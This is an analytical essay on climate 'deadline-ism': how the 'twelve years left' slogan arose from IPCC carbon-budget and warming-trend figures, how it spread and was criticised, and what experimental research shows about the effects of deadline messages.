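# Climate deadline-ism: the case against "twelve years left" and its parallels in AI timelines

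## Where did "twelve years left" come from?

Deadline-ism is the practice of urging action by announcing a fixed date after which it will be too late. The word comes from the debate over climate change, where *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the then widespread slogan that the world had twelve years left to avert catastrophe. The paper argued that the slogan misused climate science and could do political harm. A similar worry applies to public warnings that advanced AI will arrive by a stated year. In both cases, much depends on what kind of date the warning gives, and "twelve years" combined several kinds.

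The number goes back to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of scientists and economists that the United Nations first convened in 1988 and that writes its reports mainly for policymakers, as Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2018) explains. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. They also invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would involve, and it published that report on 8 October 2018.

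### From danger to a date

Asayama and colleagues trace the deadline through three translations. The first turned "danger" into a temperature limit. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments undertook to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not quantify what counted as dangerous. Scientists and negotiators considered several measures, including greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat and sea-level rise, and came to favour average global temperature. From the mid-1990s the usual limit was 2°C. The Paris Agreement added 1.5°C, at the time more as an aspiration, and after the 2018 report campaigners increasingly treated 1.5°C as the limit of safe warming.

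The IPCC never explicitly set that threshold. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) discusses the panel's best-known chart of climate risks, whose colour bands shade from white through yellow and red to purple as temperature rises. The designers blurred the bands on purpose, but some readers still took them for thresholds. Most of the 2018 findings also describe harm that increases gradually with warming. For example, the panel projected that 6% of the insect species studied would lose more than half their range at 1.5°C, and 18% at 2°C.

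The second translation turns the temperature limit into a carbon budget, which is the total CO2 that humanity can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below that limit. This works because peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 ever emitted by people, so each temperature limit corresponds to a total amount of CO2. Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018), in *Special Report: Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, estimated that people had emitted about 2,200 billion tonnes by the end of 2017. They could emit another 420 billion tonnes for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 580 billion for a 50% chance.

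The third translation divides the remaining budget by annual emissions. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the smaller budget of 420 billion tonnes would last 10 years, until the start of 2028. The date changes with other choices, such as how temperature is measured. The IPCC also calculated budgets with a second measure, which combines air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface and shows slightly less warming.

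| Measure of temperature | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget left at end of 2017 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years at 42 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 |
| Air temperature everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 |

None of these figures is twelve, though twelve falls within their range. They are also very uncertain. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change the budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, or nine and a half years at the 2018 rate, and uncertainty about past warming adds another 250 billion. Dividing the budget by annual emissions also assumes that emissions stay flat. If they fell in a straight line to zero, 420 billion tonnes would last twenty years instead of ten. Concordia University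 in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany have countdown clocks on their websites that show the seconds left until the budgets run out, but the clocks don't show the uncertainty or the assumption of flat emissions.

The IPCC's published dates for 1.5°C came from a simpler calculation that extends the observed warming trend in a straight line, without using the carbon budget. Allen and colleagues put warming so far at about 1.0°C and the rate at 0.2°C a decade. The remaining half a degree would take 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 decades, which from 2017 gives 2042. With unrounded inputs, the IPCC's FAQ gives "around 2040". The likely range is 2030 to 2052, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

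So the range was 12 to 34 years from 2018, with a best estimate of about 22, and the slogan used the early end. Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, showed that if warming had already reached 1.2°C and was continuing at 0.25°C a decade, both within the uncertainty, the remaining 0.3°C would take twelve years. Starting from 0.8°C, the low end of the estimate for past warming, and using a rate of 0.2°C a decade gives 35 years, roughly the late end of the range.

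The budget of 420 billion tonnes could run out in 2028, but the trend reaches 1.5°C only around 2040. Most of the gap comes from differences in probability and temperature measure. The 420 billion tonnes give a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, whereas 2040 is a central estimate. The budget rises to 770 billion tonnes (the last row of the table) for an even chance with the temperature measure that the IPCC used for the trend, and it would then last until 2036.

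### The other 2030

Asayama and colleagues state that the "12 years" rhetoric originates from the range of 12 to 34 years. Another possible source is the IPCC's computer-modelled pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (passing a temperature limit for a time and returning below it later). In those pathways, global CO2 emissions fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. (For 2°C, the cut by 2030 is about 25%, with net zero around 2070.) Here 2030 is an interim point on the way to net zero, unrelated to the early end of the forecast, which happens to fall in the same year.

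*Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?* (Hulme, 2019) gives both explanations without choosing between them, although Hulme co-wrote the five-author commentary that did choose. Piers Forster, a climate scientist at Leeds and another drafting author of the IPCC summary, however, said in a fact check on the site of CEDMO, a European fact-checking hub, that the 2030 date "comes really from" the need to halve emissions.

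Forster's account seems likelier for most of the press coverage. To get twelve years from the forecast, a journalist would have had to ignore the best estimate and the late end of the range, whereas the finding about emissions cuts gives 2030 directly. The Nation's *1.5 to Stay Alive, Says a Landmark UN Climate Report* explicitly called the next 12 years decisive because emissions had to fall by 45% by 2030. If that is right, the usual complaint that campaigners picked the scariest end of a range is mostly unfair to them, and the mistake was to treat an interim milestone as a point of no return.

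This debate involves three kinds of date. A threshold forecast is an estimate of when something will happen, such as warming reaching 1.5°C. A target date is the date by which someone has committed, or been urged, to finish a task, such as cutting emissions by 45% by 2030. A point-of-no-return date is one after which, according to whoever announces it, action is useless.

The IPCC supplied a threshold forecast and a date that campaigners could reasonably adopt as a target, but no date for a point of no return. The closest its summary comes is a warning that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger instabilities in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, raising the sea by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years. That would be a point of no return for the ice, but the panel tied it to a temperature range rather than a year, gave it only medium confidence, and never suggested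 that cutting emissions afterwards would be pointless. Someone who says "we have twelve years left" could mean any of the three dates, and a listener can't tell which.

### How the slogan spread

On the day the IPCC published its report, the Guardian ran an article by its environment editor, Jonathan Watts, under the headline *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018). Watts was more careful in his opening sentence, writing that scientists saw "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C, and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen the risks of drought, floods, heat and poverty. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, think the article combined two separate statements from the report into one warning.

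Other newsrooms took a similar approach. Herr's *Stop the Clock* quotes headlines from CNN, which gave the planet "until 2030 to stem catastrophic climate change", and the Independent, which gave it twelve years "until the world as we know it is lost". The number was not yet fixed, and one outlet in Carbon Brief's press round-up gave "barely 10 years". Grist reports that coverage of climate change in 2018 peaked on 8 October, but that most of the fifty biggest US newspapers did not mention the report on their homepages that morning.

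Boykoff and Pearman (2019), in *Now or Never*, studied how this coverage shaped the deadline. According to the summary of their results in *Communicating climate futures* (Painter, Marshall and Leitzell, 2024), the number of climate stories worldwide rose by 43% from September to October 2018, and the IPCC report contributed to the rise. Numerous articles cited 2030 as a deadline for action, which Boykoff and Pearman attributed to a headline-driven reading of the 45% finding. "Numerous" is not a proportion, so we know that the deadline reading was common but not how common. The study lends some support to Forster's account of where the number came from.

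Roz Pidcock, the former head of communications for the IPCC group that assesses the physical science, told Herr that 2030 was never part of the messaging and "came as a surprise". Pidcock said the coverage first described twelve years as the time left to halve emissions, and later as the time left to save the world.

The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used both versions, in the opposite order. Early in 2019, in an interview about the Green New Deal, a plan for public spending on climate and inequality, she said young people thought the world would end in 12 years unless somebody dealt with climate change. In a video that April, she said scientists had given the world 12 years to halve emissions, or hundreds of millions of people would be more likely to face food and water shortages, poverty and death. The second version is a fair paraphrase of the IPCC, apart from the word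 "deadline". So the two messages probably circulated together, and the same person could switch between them.

Asayama and colleagues write that the headlines "sparked" calls for radical action, including the school strikes. That is too strong for the strikes. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish schoolgirl who started them, began striking alone in August 2018, two months before the report came out, according to Hulme's chronology. *Voices of a generation*, a study of youth climate activism, more plausibly describes the report as the factual background to the movement's demands. Thunberg's speeches also drew on the carbon budget, calling for politics and economics based on how little of it remained. WRI's *We Have Less Time than You Think to Jump-start Climate Action* describes banners reading "12 years to save the Earth" as a frequent sight at the front of the marches, and objects that the wording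 allows too much time, because global emissions had to start falling almost at once.

By then the slogan had spread beyond the protest movement. Bernie Sanders, Beto O'Rourke and the former US secretary of state John Kerry all used it, and Pearce and Lindemer found it at the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme as well as among Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise Movement activists. But when Painter and colleagues examined 252 online articles about the IPCC's next round of reports, in 2021 and 2022, they found very few stories of the "only 12 years to act" type.

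### Allen's correction

Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist, was the lead author responsible for the part of the 2018 report that covered how close the world was to 1.5°C of warming. On 26 April 2019 he published a reply to the slogan, addressed to the striking teenagers, whom he supported. He complained that slogan writers never made clear whether chaos would arrive after twelve years or whether people had twelve years to avert it, and said that both versions were misleading.

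Allen objected to the first version because 1.5°C would probably arrive around 2040. It could come by 2030, but another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of those teenagers, who would be taxpayers by then. Allen asked, "And what will they think then?" Allen also wrote that the IPCC had not drawn a boundary at 1.5°C with "climate dragons" beyond it, and that harm was already happening.

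The 2040 estimate has held up less well than the rest of the argument. On 28 October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, conceded that the world had failed to avoid going above 1.5°C "in the next few years", a remark that opens the *Nature* comment *As we breach 1.5 °C* (2026). The early end of the IPCC's range, 2030, now looks more accurate than the middle. It was a decent forecast of when warming would cross 1.5°C, but that doesn't support the claim that disaster begins then.

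Allen answered the second version by saying that halving emissions by 2030 requires cuts to begin immediately, so nobody has twelve years to act. Success is not guaranteed even then, and it would still make sense to keep trying if emissions had not halved by 2030. The cost keeps growing, though, because each year of delay adds about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 that today's teenagers may later have to scrub out of the air. At £200 a tonne, that would cost £8 trillion for each year of delay.

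Allen also said that few scientists were saying this in public because whenever they criticise an environmental slogan, people who want to dismiss climate change seize on their words. According to Pearce and Lindemer, the IPCC itself never issued an official clarification. Later in 2019, Asayama and colleagues called that silence irresponsible.

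## Why do Asayama and colleagues call a climate deadline dangerous?

Mike Hulme, one of the five authors, had made part of the case three years earlier, when a previous countdown ran out. On 1 August 2008, Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to avoid a climatic disaster, and the foundation and its partners launched a countdown clock. The 100 months ended on 1 December 2016. A few days later, Hulme (2016) concluded in *Deadline-ism* that nothing had changed for the climate. The world had crossed no tipping point that day, and Hulme doubted that anyone could know when it would cross one.

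Hulme was more interested in how countdowns affect the people who hear them. People who believe that action is useless after a certain date have no reason to act once it has passed, and may feel helpless or apathetic. Others may turn cynical when they notice that the world hasn't ended. Hulme took this point from Stefan Skrimshire's short film *Beyond the Tipping Point* (2011) and added a comparison with religious movements that predict the end of the world to rally the faithful. The more reflective movements, Hulme wrote, had realised that a deadline is a poor way to evangelise. Hulme also objected on moral grounds that a deadline makes the reason for acting depend on a forecast, when it should come from care, duty or character. In Hulme's view, it is never too late to act, even in 2050.

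This worry about fatalism rests partly on logic and partly on guesswork. The logic holds for point-of-no-return dates, since anyone who sincerely believes in one should give up once it passes. But a film and an analogy with religion can't show how many people reason that way. Hulme (2023), writing in The Times, cited a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, more than half of whom thought humanity was doomed. So fatalism is common among the young, but the survey doesn't show whether countdowns caused it.

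### Moving the deadline

In their 2019 commentary, Asayama and colleagues mention fatalism only briefly and start with politicians. A deadline based on a carbon budget depends on emissions. Cutting emissions slows the countdown, reaching net zero stops it, and removing CO2 from the air reverses it. Asayama and colleagues expect politicians facing a tight deadline to look for ways to extend it, and they describe two.

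One way to move the deadline is to allow overshoot. Suppose the budget is 420 billion tonnes of CO2. If people may emit 620 billion tonnes and remove 200 billion later, the net total is the same, but at 42 billion tonnes a year the deadline moves from ten years away to nearly fifteen. Warming passes the limit in the meantime, and whether it comes back down depends on removal that other people will have to carry out decades later. A government can therefore claim to be still on course when it has only redefined the budget.

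The other is solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere. This could stop warming quickly without cutting emissions. Asayama and colleagues call it "borrowing time", because the CO2 stays in the air and the warming returns if the reflecting stops. Unless large-scale carbon removal takes that CO2 out of the air, the deadline has to be extended indefinitely.

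The idea that people under time pressure borrow too much comes from experiments that Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir published in 2012. They gave some players very little time or very few turns in laboratory games, and those players borrowed more than was good for their scores. This is real evidence about people playing games, but applying it to governments choosing a climate policy is an analogy. Asayama and colleagues name no politician who turned to geoengineering because of a deadline.

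There is better evidence that the dates move. Oliver Geden, another of the five and a climate policy specialist, has pointed to several cases. In 2009 a group of Nobel laureates signed a memorandum saying that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming to 2°C. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, and five co-authors wrote in *Nature* that emissions had to start falling by 2020. Then the IPCC's 2018 report raised its estimate of the remaining carbon budget by about 300 billion tonnes. This added roughly seven years at the current rate of emissions, and the countdown clocks had to be reset.

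| Announced | By | Deadline | What had to happen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tony Blair, UK prime minister | 2016 to 2021 | Steps to avoid "catastrophic tipping points" |
| 2008 | New Economics Foundation | December 2016 | Action to avoid a possible tipping point |
| 2009 | Nobel laureates | 2015 | Emissions peak, for 2°C |
| 2017 | Figueres and co-authors | 2020 | Emissions begin to fall, for the Paris goals |
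| 2022 | IPCC | Before 2025 | Emissions peak, for 1.5°C or 2°C |

In the last three rows, the latest year for emissions to peak moves from 2015 to 2020 to 2025, with 2°C among the goals each time. This doesn't mean the earlier scientists were wrong, because a later peak can lead to the same temperature if emissions then fall faster or people remove more CO2. Each date depended on assumptions that the next group relaxed.

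The deadline on the clock above Union Square in New York has drifted in the same way. Hayes (2021), a Cambridge master's student, recorded in the essay *The climate emergency* that the clock's website showed 6 years and 333 days left in early 2021, which put the deadline around the start of 2028. When Hulme looked in July 2023, there were 5 years and 363 days left, and the deadline had moved to 22 July 2029. Almost two and a half years had passed, but the time left had fallen by only eleven months.

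Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), by the environmental law researcher Jesse Reynolds, revisited the 2017 article when its three years were up. Figueres and her co-authors had wanted electric cars to make up 15% of new sales by 2020, but the share in 2019 was 2.6%. Climate finance was $546 billion in 2018, against a goal of $1 trillion a year. None of the specific goals for which Reynolds found figures had been met or was on track. Reynolds noted that the article was carefully worded, saying only that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable", and he predicted that its authors or others would extend the deadline. Two years later the IPCC gave the date as before 2025. Supporters of the campaign had been less careful in 2017. The trade union leader Sharan Burrow told Popular Science, in *Researchers say we have three years to act on climate change*, that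 2020 was "a hard deadline" with "no turning back".

But in these cases it was mostly researchers and campaigners who moved the date, whereas Asayama and colleagues had warned about politicians. The history also can't show that the deadlines caused any delay, because emissions might have risen just as fast without them.

### Narrow minds and emergencies

The experiments on scarcity also found that people who are short of something concentrate on it and neglect everything else, an effect called "tunnelling". Asayama and colleagues infer that countdown clocks will reduce climate policy to hitting a numerical target, at the expense of justice and sustainability. Asayama developed this argument further in 2021. Scarcity also has a benefit, which Mullainathan and Shafir call the "focus dividend", and Asayama allows that the twelve-year slogan may have produced one by making the crisis feel urgent.

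Asayama gives the example of who gets to extract the last fossil fuels. Under a tight carbon budget, the efficient choice is to leave the reserves that are most expensive to extract in the ground. Some of those reserves may belong to very poor countries that want the income for development, and people debating how to stay within the budget can easily overlook them. Asayama also fears that scarcity leaves little room for politics, because democracies decide slowly and a shrinking budget seems to require managers. In Asayama's view, Western governments set a precedent by responding to the pandemic in this managerial way.

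Asayama would replace talk of scarcity with a language of "emancipation" and care, in which people imagine how to live well in a changing climate. One model is Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, which treated climate change as a question of how people ought to live. Another is an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen on what is still worth doing if warming passes 2°C. The third, the Green New Deal, fits the argument poorly. Asayama praises the plan for bringing healthcare, housing and jobs into climate policy, but also says that a sense of urgency, fuelled by the twelve-year slogan, gave rise to it. If so, the deadline's best-known product widened the debate, which is the opposite of tunnelling. The proposed alternative also gives a minister little help in deciding when to close a coal plant.

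The commentary's argument about emergencies is more political. After the 2018 report, campaigners pressed parliaments, cities and universities to declare a climate emergency, and the UK parliament did. Asayama and colleagues object that such a declaration has no fixed content, so others can use it to justify what they already wanted, including geoengineering and authoritarian government. Their warning about this misuse is conjecture, though some writers have certainly wanted to suspend democracy for the climate's sake. Hayes names James Lovelock, who called for it in 2009, nine years before anyone said "twelve years left". The idea therefore doesn't depend on a deadline, though a deadline might win it a larger audience.

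### Lost trust and lost audiences

Asayama and colleagues call the cry-wolf effect "a more fundamental problem". Countdown clocks suggest a sudden disaster, but most harm from climate change is likely to be gradual or intermittent. If the date passes without the expected disaster, people may stop trusting climate science. They also say that alarm will only reach people who are already worried, and that it will alienate the rest and make lasting agreement between parties harder.

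They cite no research for either claim, which is odd because these two dangers would be the easiest to test and the commentary has references for most of its other steps. They also hedge only one of the claims, writing that a missed deadline "might" provoke cynicism but stating the claim about audiences without qualification. The passage ends by calling deadline-ism "at once both ineffectual and self-defeating", yet two pages earlier they credit the twelve-year headlines with sparking school strikes around the world. It is hard to call a slogan that did that ineffectual, unless "effective" means something like cutting emissions.

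Corbin Trent, a spokesman for Ocasio-Cortez, defended the deadline against scientists' objections in Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019). He said people could "quibble about the phraseology" but that climate change was already hurting people. Some scientists who spoke to Live Science for *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* also thought that activists have a different job from researchers and need simple goals.

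### In defence of dates

The angriest reply came within days from Sou, who writes HotWhopper, a blog that criticises climate denial. Sou (2019), in *Don't kill climate deadlines*, called the commentary "very silly" and Asayama and colleagues "delayers", but also made a serious argument that planning requires dates: "If you don't set any deadlines you most definitely won't meet them." A government that wants net zero has to decide whether to approve one more coal mine, whether to support wind farms this year or in five years, and how to pay for roads once electric cars take over. Nobody can plan this without dates. If a date slips, the planners can reset it and still finish the task.

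Sou also answers the cry-wolf worry by arguing that if the world misses a deadline, the fault lies with governments, because scientists gave them plenty of warning. People who deny climate change will attack scientists whatever happens, and Sou would rather put up with that than share the blame for letting the damage happen. Sou also argues for shorter deadlines, citing a study by Meng Zhu, Rajesh Bagchi and Stefan Hock on the "mere deadline effect". When a deadline is far away, people tend to overestimate how hard the task is and how many resources it needs, and they put it off.

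Both sides therefore extrapolate from individual psychology and reach opposite conclusions. Sou's comparisons, which include a doctoral thesis, a mortgage and a wedding, have a further weakness. In each case, the person who hears the deadline is the one who has to meet it and bears the consequences of missing it. The slogan's audience was the general public, who can't halve global emissions and can only press governments to do so.

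In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (New York Times, September 2019), Wagner and Samaras called the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". It is wrong because nothing ends in 2030 and it will never be too late to cut emissions. But infrastructure lasts, so decisions made this decade lock in emissions for a long time. A car sold in 2020 may still be on the road in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s are still running. Ten to twelve years is also close enough to focus attention and leaves enough time for large changes to take effect.

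Other defenders objected to the fact-checkers. In March 2019 the news agency AP (2019) faulted Beto O'Rourke, then running for president, for saying that the world had "no more than 12 years to take incredibly bold action". Andrew Jones, whose think tank Climate Interactive had produced some of the report's scenarios, told ThinkProgress that O'Rourke was right, since the report called for cuts of 30% to 50% by 2030. Scientific American's *Don’t Fact-Check Scientific Judgment Calls* went further, arguing that the twelve years were a collective judgment by 86 experts, which allows a range of fair readings and can't be fact-checked. AP had also faulted Elizabeth Warren, who spoke of eleven years in which to halve emissions, and the argument defends her well. It is a weak defense of Pete Buttigieg's "12 years before we reach the horizon of catastrophe", since the experts had made no such judgment.

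All these replies are strongest when they defend target dates. Asayama and colleagues, however, define the deadline as the point after which policy is "too late", so the two sides are often arguing about different things. Wagner and Samaras agree that 2030 is not such a point, and nothing in Asayama and colleagues' commentary rules out a plan to halve emissions by then. The arguments about fatalism and crying wolf hardly apply to target dates.

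The other arguments also apply to target dates. Governments can postpone a target date as easily as any other, and they can pursue it so narrowly that they neglect fairness. Sou's reply answers these arguments directly, and I think it has the better case on postponement, because Asayama and colleagues never make the useful comparison between a date that slips and no date at all.

The two kinds of date can also be hard to tell apart. The European Geosciences Union's press release *Deadline for climate action* (2018) reported a calculation that strong action had to begin before 2035 to keep warming below 2°C. The researchers called this a "point of no return". It may be one for the 2°C goal, but not for the climate as a whole, because 2.1°C of warming would still be better than 2.5°C. A July 2019 BBC article by Matt McGrath, headlined "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months", had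 a similar ambiguity. McGrath reasoned that if emissions are to fall 45% by 2030, and governments plan five or ten years ahead, their plans must be ready by the end of 2020. That is an ordinary planning date, but the headline made it the time left to save the planet.

### What did the IPCC do?

Asayama and colleagues ended by demanding that the IPCC openly challenge the slogan. The panel presents itself as neutral on policy, but they argued that its findings are unavoidably political and that its report had helped create the slogan. They accepted that activists might object.

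Asayama and colleagues were a little unfair to complain that the IPCC and most climate scientists had kept silent. In January 2019 Gavin Schmidt, who leads NASA's climate institute in New York, told Axios that "all the time-limited frames are bullshit". In March Jim Skea, a co-chair of the 2018 report, told AP that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world", and that the harm grows as the world warms but "there is no cliff edge". Skea's statement was almost exactly the correction they asked for four months later, though it came from one official answering a reporter.

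The IPCC does correct the press on other matters. It publicly rejected a claim in the Mail on Sunday that one of its summaries had an "alarmist spin", Carbon Brief reported. In May 2026 it issued a clarification because journalists had wrongly attributed a paper on climate scenarios to it. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit Allen's suspicion that scientists are slower to correct a slogan when it comes from environmentalists.

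By 2022 the panel's own publicity sounded more like a deadline. In the IPCC's press release *Climate change* (2022), the biologist Hans-Otto Pörtner warned of "a brief and rapidly closing window to secure a liveable future", which implies a point of no return but gives no date. Skea was more careful in the IPCC's *The evidence is clear* (2022), where he tied "now or never" to the target of holding warming to 1.5°C. That press release also said that emissions had to peak "before 2025 at the latest", and that even then overshoot was "almost inevitable", although temperatures could return below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

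Many people misread that date too. McGrath (2022), in *Climate change*, reported that it seemed to allow emissions to rise for another three years, when the scientists meant that emissions had to fall immediately. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe had raised this danger with Axios in 2019, pointing out that twelve years can seem like a long time. The commentary does not list this danger, which is one of the few dangers of deadlines that anyone has observed.

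Skea became chair of the IPCC in July 2023 and took up the fatalism argument in the first interviews. According to DW's *Don't overstate 1.5 degrees C threat, new IPCC head says* (2023), Skea said that constant messages of doom paralyse people and that the world "won't end if it warms by more than 1.5 degrees", though it will be more dangerous. Some activists were furious. Common Dreams' *Shock and Despair Are Logical Reactions to the Climate Emergency* criticised the remarks as out of touch with people whose lives climate change had already damaged, and as helpful to the fossil fuel industry.

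Skea has not stopped using dates altogether. In September 2024 the new chair called the agreements due at the following year's UN climate summit "absolutely critical" (Wallace, 2024, *UN climate boss*). In Bonn in June 2026, Skea said that the world would almost inevitably soon pass 1.5°C, which Skea called "the warming level beyond which risks start to accelerate", according to PINA, a Pacific news service. This makes 1.5°C sound more like a threshold than Skea's 2019 comments to AP did, but Skea concluded that countries urgently need to adapt.

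## Do deadline messages backfire?

Asayama and colleagues predicted how audiences would react to a climate deadline, but they had no experimental evidence. Patrice Kohl, who studies communication at the University of Central Florida, and Neil Stenhouse, of the Organizing Empowerment Project in Washington, published a direct test in 2021. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people from an online panel to three groups. One read a news article that gave the twelve-year deadline, another read a version that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the control group read nothing.

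Readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat than the control group did, and were keener for the government to make it a priority. They also scored higher on response efficacy, the belief that individual or group action would make a difference, which is close to the opposite of fatalism. In the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, Kohl said the researchers had found no sign of disengagement "or other counterproductive responses".

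The refutation also raised response efficacy, perhaps because, as Kohl suggests, it told readers that action helps at any time. But only the deadline article significantly raised support for political action. This is weaker evidence for the deadline message than it seems, because Kohl and Stenhouse compared each article with no article. One effect can reach statistical significance while the other narrowly misses it, even if the two are almost the same size, and the University of Central Florida reports only the direction of the effects, not their size.

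When the control group reads nothing, it is also hard to tell whether the deadline made people more concerned or whether any article about climate change would have. Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping points ahead?*, found something like this in an online experiment with 398 people. Some participants read that temperatures would climb steadily if emissions didn't fall, and saw a straight-line graph. Others read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and saw a curve bending upwards. Both groups were willing to give more money to environmental organisations than people who had seen no message.

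In that experiment, talk of tipping points didn't make people feel helpless, as Hulme and other critics had argued it could, or take the risk more seriously, as its supporters had hoped. People who read about thresholds did think abrupt change was more likely than people who read the gradual version did, but they didn't see the consequences as more catastrophic or harder to control, and their response efficacy (their belief that action would help) was no different. Formanski and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a small-to-medium effect, but they could have missed a smaller one. Their message also gave no date, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a deadline.

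In the fourth study of *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024) tried to test how the expected timing of a climate disaster affects people's willingness to protest. The participants, 222 mostly young and left-leaning people in Germany, read an interview with an invented climate researcher. In one version the destruction was a few years away ("We don't have time"), and in the other it would come later than expected ("We still have time to act"). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much risk they perceived, so the experiment can't show whether timing matters. This may be partly because the risk questions were mostly about how likely various harms were, and someone can be sure of a disaster whether it is three years away or thirty. Uysal and colleagues suspect that Germans were already too worried for a made-up article to move them.

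Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment is the best evidence here on deadline-ism itself, but it tested one article and measured only what people said straight after reading it. Shehata, Glogger and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 1,956 people in Sweden (*Same News Frames, Different Issues*) and found that people responded mainly to the message they had read most recently. This suggests that the next article could undo the effect of a deadline. Repetition might also change the effect. According to earlier research cited in *Communicating climate change and health to specific target groups*, people who keep seeing frightening images of the future can lose interest or get angry.

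Most importantly, the deadline in the experiment was still years away. Kohl and Stenhouse have good evidence that people don't give up as soon as they hear a deadline, but Hulme was more worried about how people react when a deadline they believed in passes, which the experiment didn't test.

### What urgency can buy

Countdowns do attract attention. Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, looked at 24 years of online news about climate change and found that 93% of the articles gave a calendar date, such as "by 2030". Few gave the time remaining, as "within seven years" and "twelve years left" do. Tetik and Faro suspected that the time-left wording was more effective, and tested this in online experiments and one field test. In the field test, a news platform sent notifications to 23,035 users, saying that drought would displace 700 million people either "by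 2030" or "in 7 years".

| What Tetik and Faro measured | Time-left frame | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Users who clicked on the drought notification | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| People who chose a charity for Andean bears over one for sea turtles | 54% | 41% |
| How far off the bears' extinction felt (1 = very short time, 7 = very long) | 2.70 | 3.25 |
| How far off the Amazon's change to savannah felt (same scale) | 2.17 | 2.46 |

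Going by these rounded figures, the countdown drew about 30% more clicks, or about six extra readers for every thousand notifications. Faro gives 25%, from around 20,000 readers, in London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*. The effect seems to depend on dread. When Tetik and Faro told people that the bears would still have a healthy population at the stated time, that time felt about equally far off in both wordings. The *Journal of Consumer Research* has since published the research, according to King's College London's *Is that the time?* (July 2026).

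The drought notification was a threshold forecast, and neither version suggested that action would be useless after 2030. The results support counting down to an expected event, but not telling people that it will soon be too late. Tetik and Faro also assume that people do more about a threat that feels close, which may not hold in general. According to Lab Manager's *Most People Feel ‘Psychologically Close’ to Climate Change*, a review in *One Earth* found "no consistent evidence" that seeing climate change as distant hinders action.

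*Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, 2021) reports a survey of 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. People who saw climate change as urgent tended to support policies that required little personal sacrifice, such as long-term targets for temperature and emissions. They were no more likely than others to support policies that required visible sacrifices, such as eating less meat or driving less. In experiments within the survey, changing how the message presented time raised neither policy support nor dread.

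This doesn't contradict the results on clicks and donations, because Fesenfeld and Rinscheid measured something harder to change. Kohl and Stenhouse also measured something easier to change. Wanting the government to make climate change a priority commits a respondent to nothing, so a sense of urgency could be expected to raise that kind of support.

Explaining what costly policies were for did help. Rinscheid and Fesenfeld also recommend pairing talk of urgency with near-term solutions that work, according to Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*. Other messages may work better than urgency even for the easy tasks. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, including some aimed at response efficacy and some that had people think about the future. Stressing the social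 relevance of climate news worked best to get people to share it.

These experiments measure how much people support or share. They don't test Asayama and colleagues' other worry, tunnelling, which would affect the quality of decisions. Orlove (2021), of the Columbia Climate School, wrote that urgency can focus or distract people, and that it isn't clear that feeling more of it improves their climate decisions.

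### Alarm and the unconvinced

Asayama and colleagues claimed that alarm reaches only people who are already worried and alienates the rest. In the largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message, called "doom and gloom", presented real facts about the effects of climate change in the style of alarming news coverage. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The doom message wasn't built around a deadline, so it tests only the alarm that deadlines share with other frightening messages.

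The results on polarisation were mixed. The doom message lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to about 65 on a scale of 100). The average was 86, so these people were a minority, but they are the ones campaigners still have to persuade. Yet the same message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message, and it worked even on sceptics.

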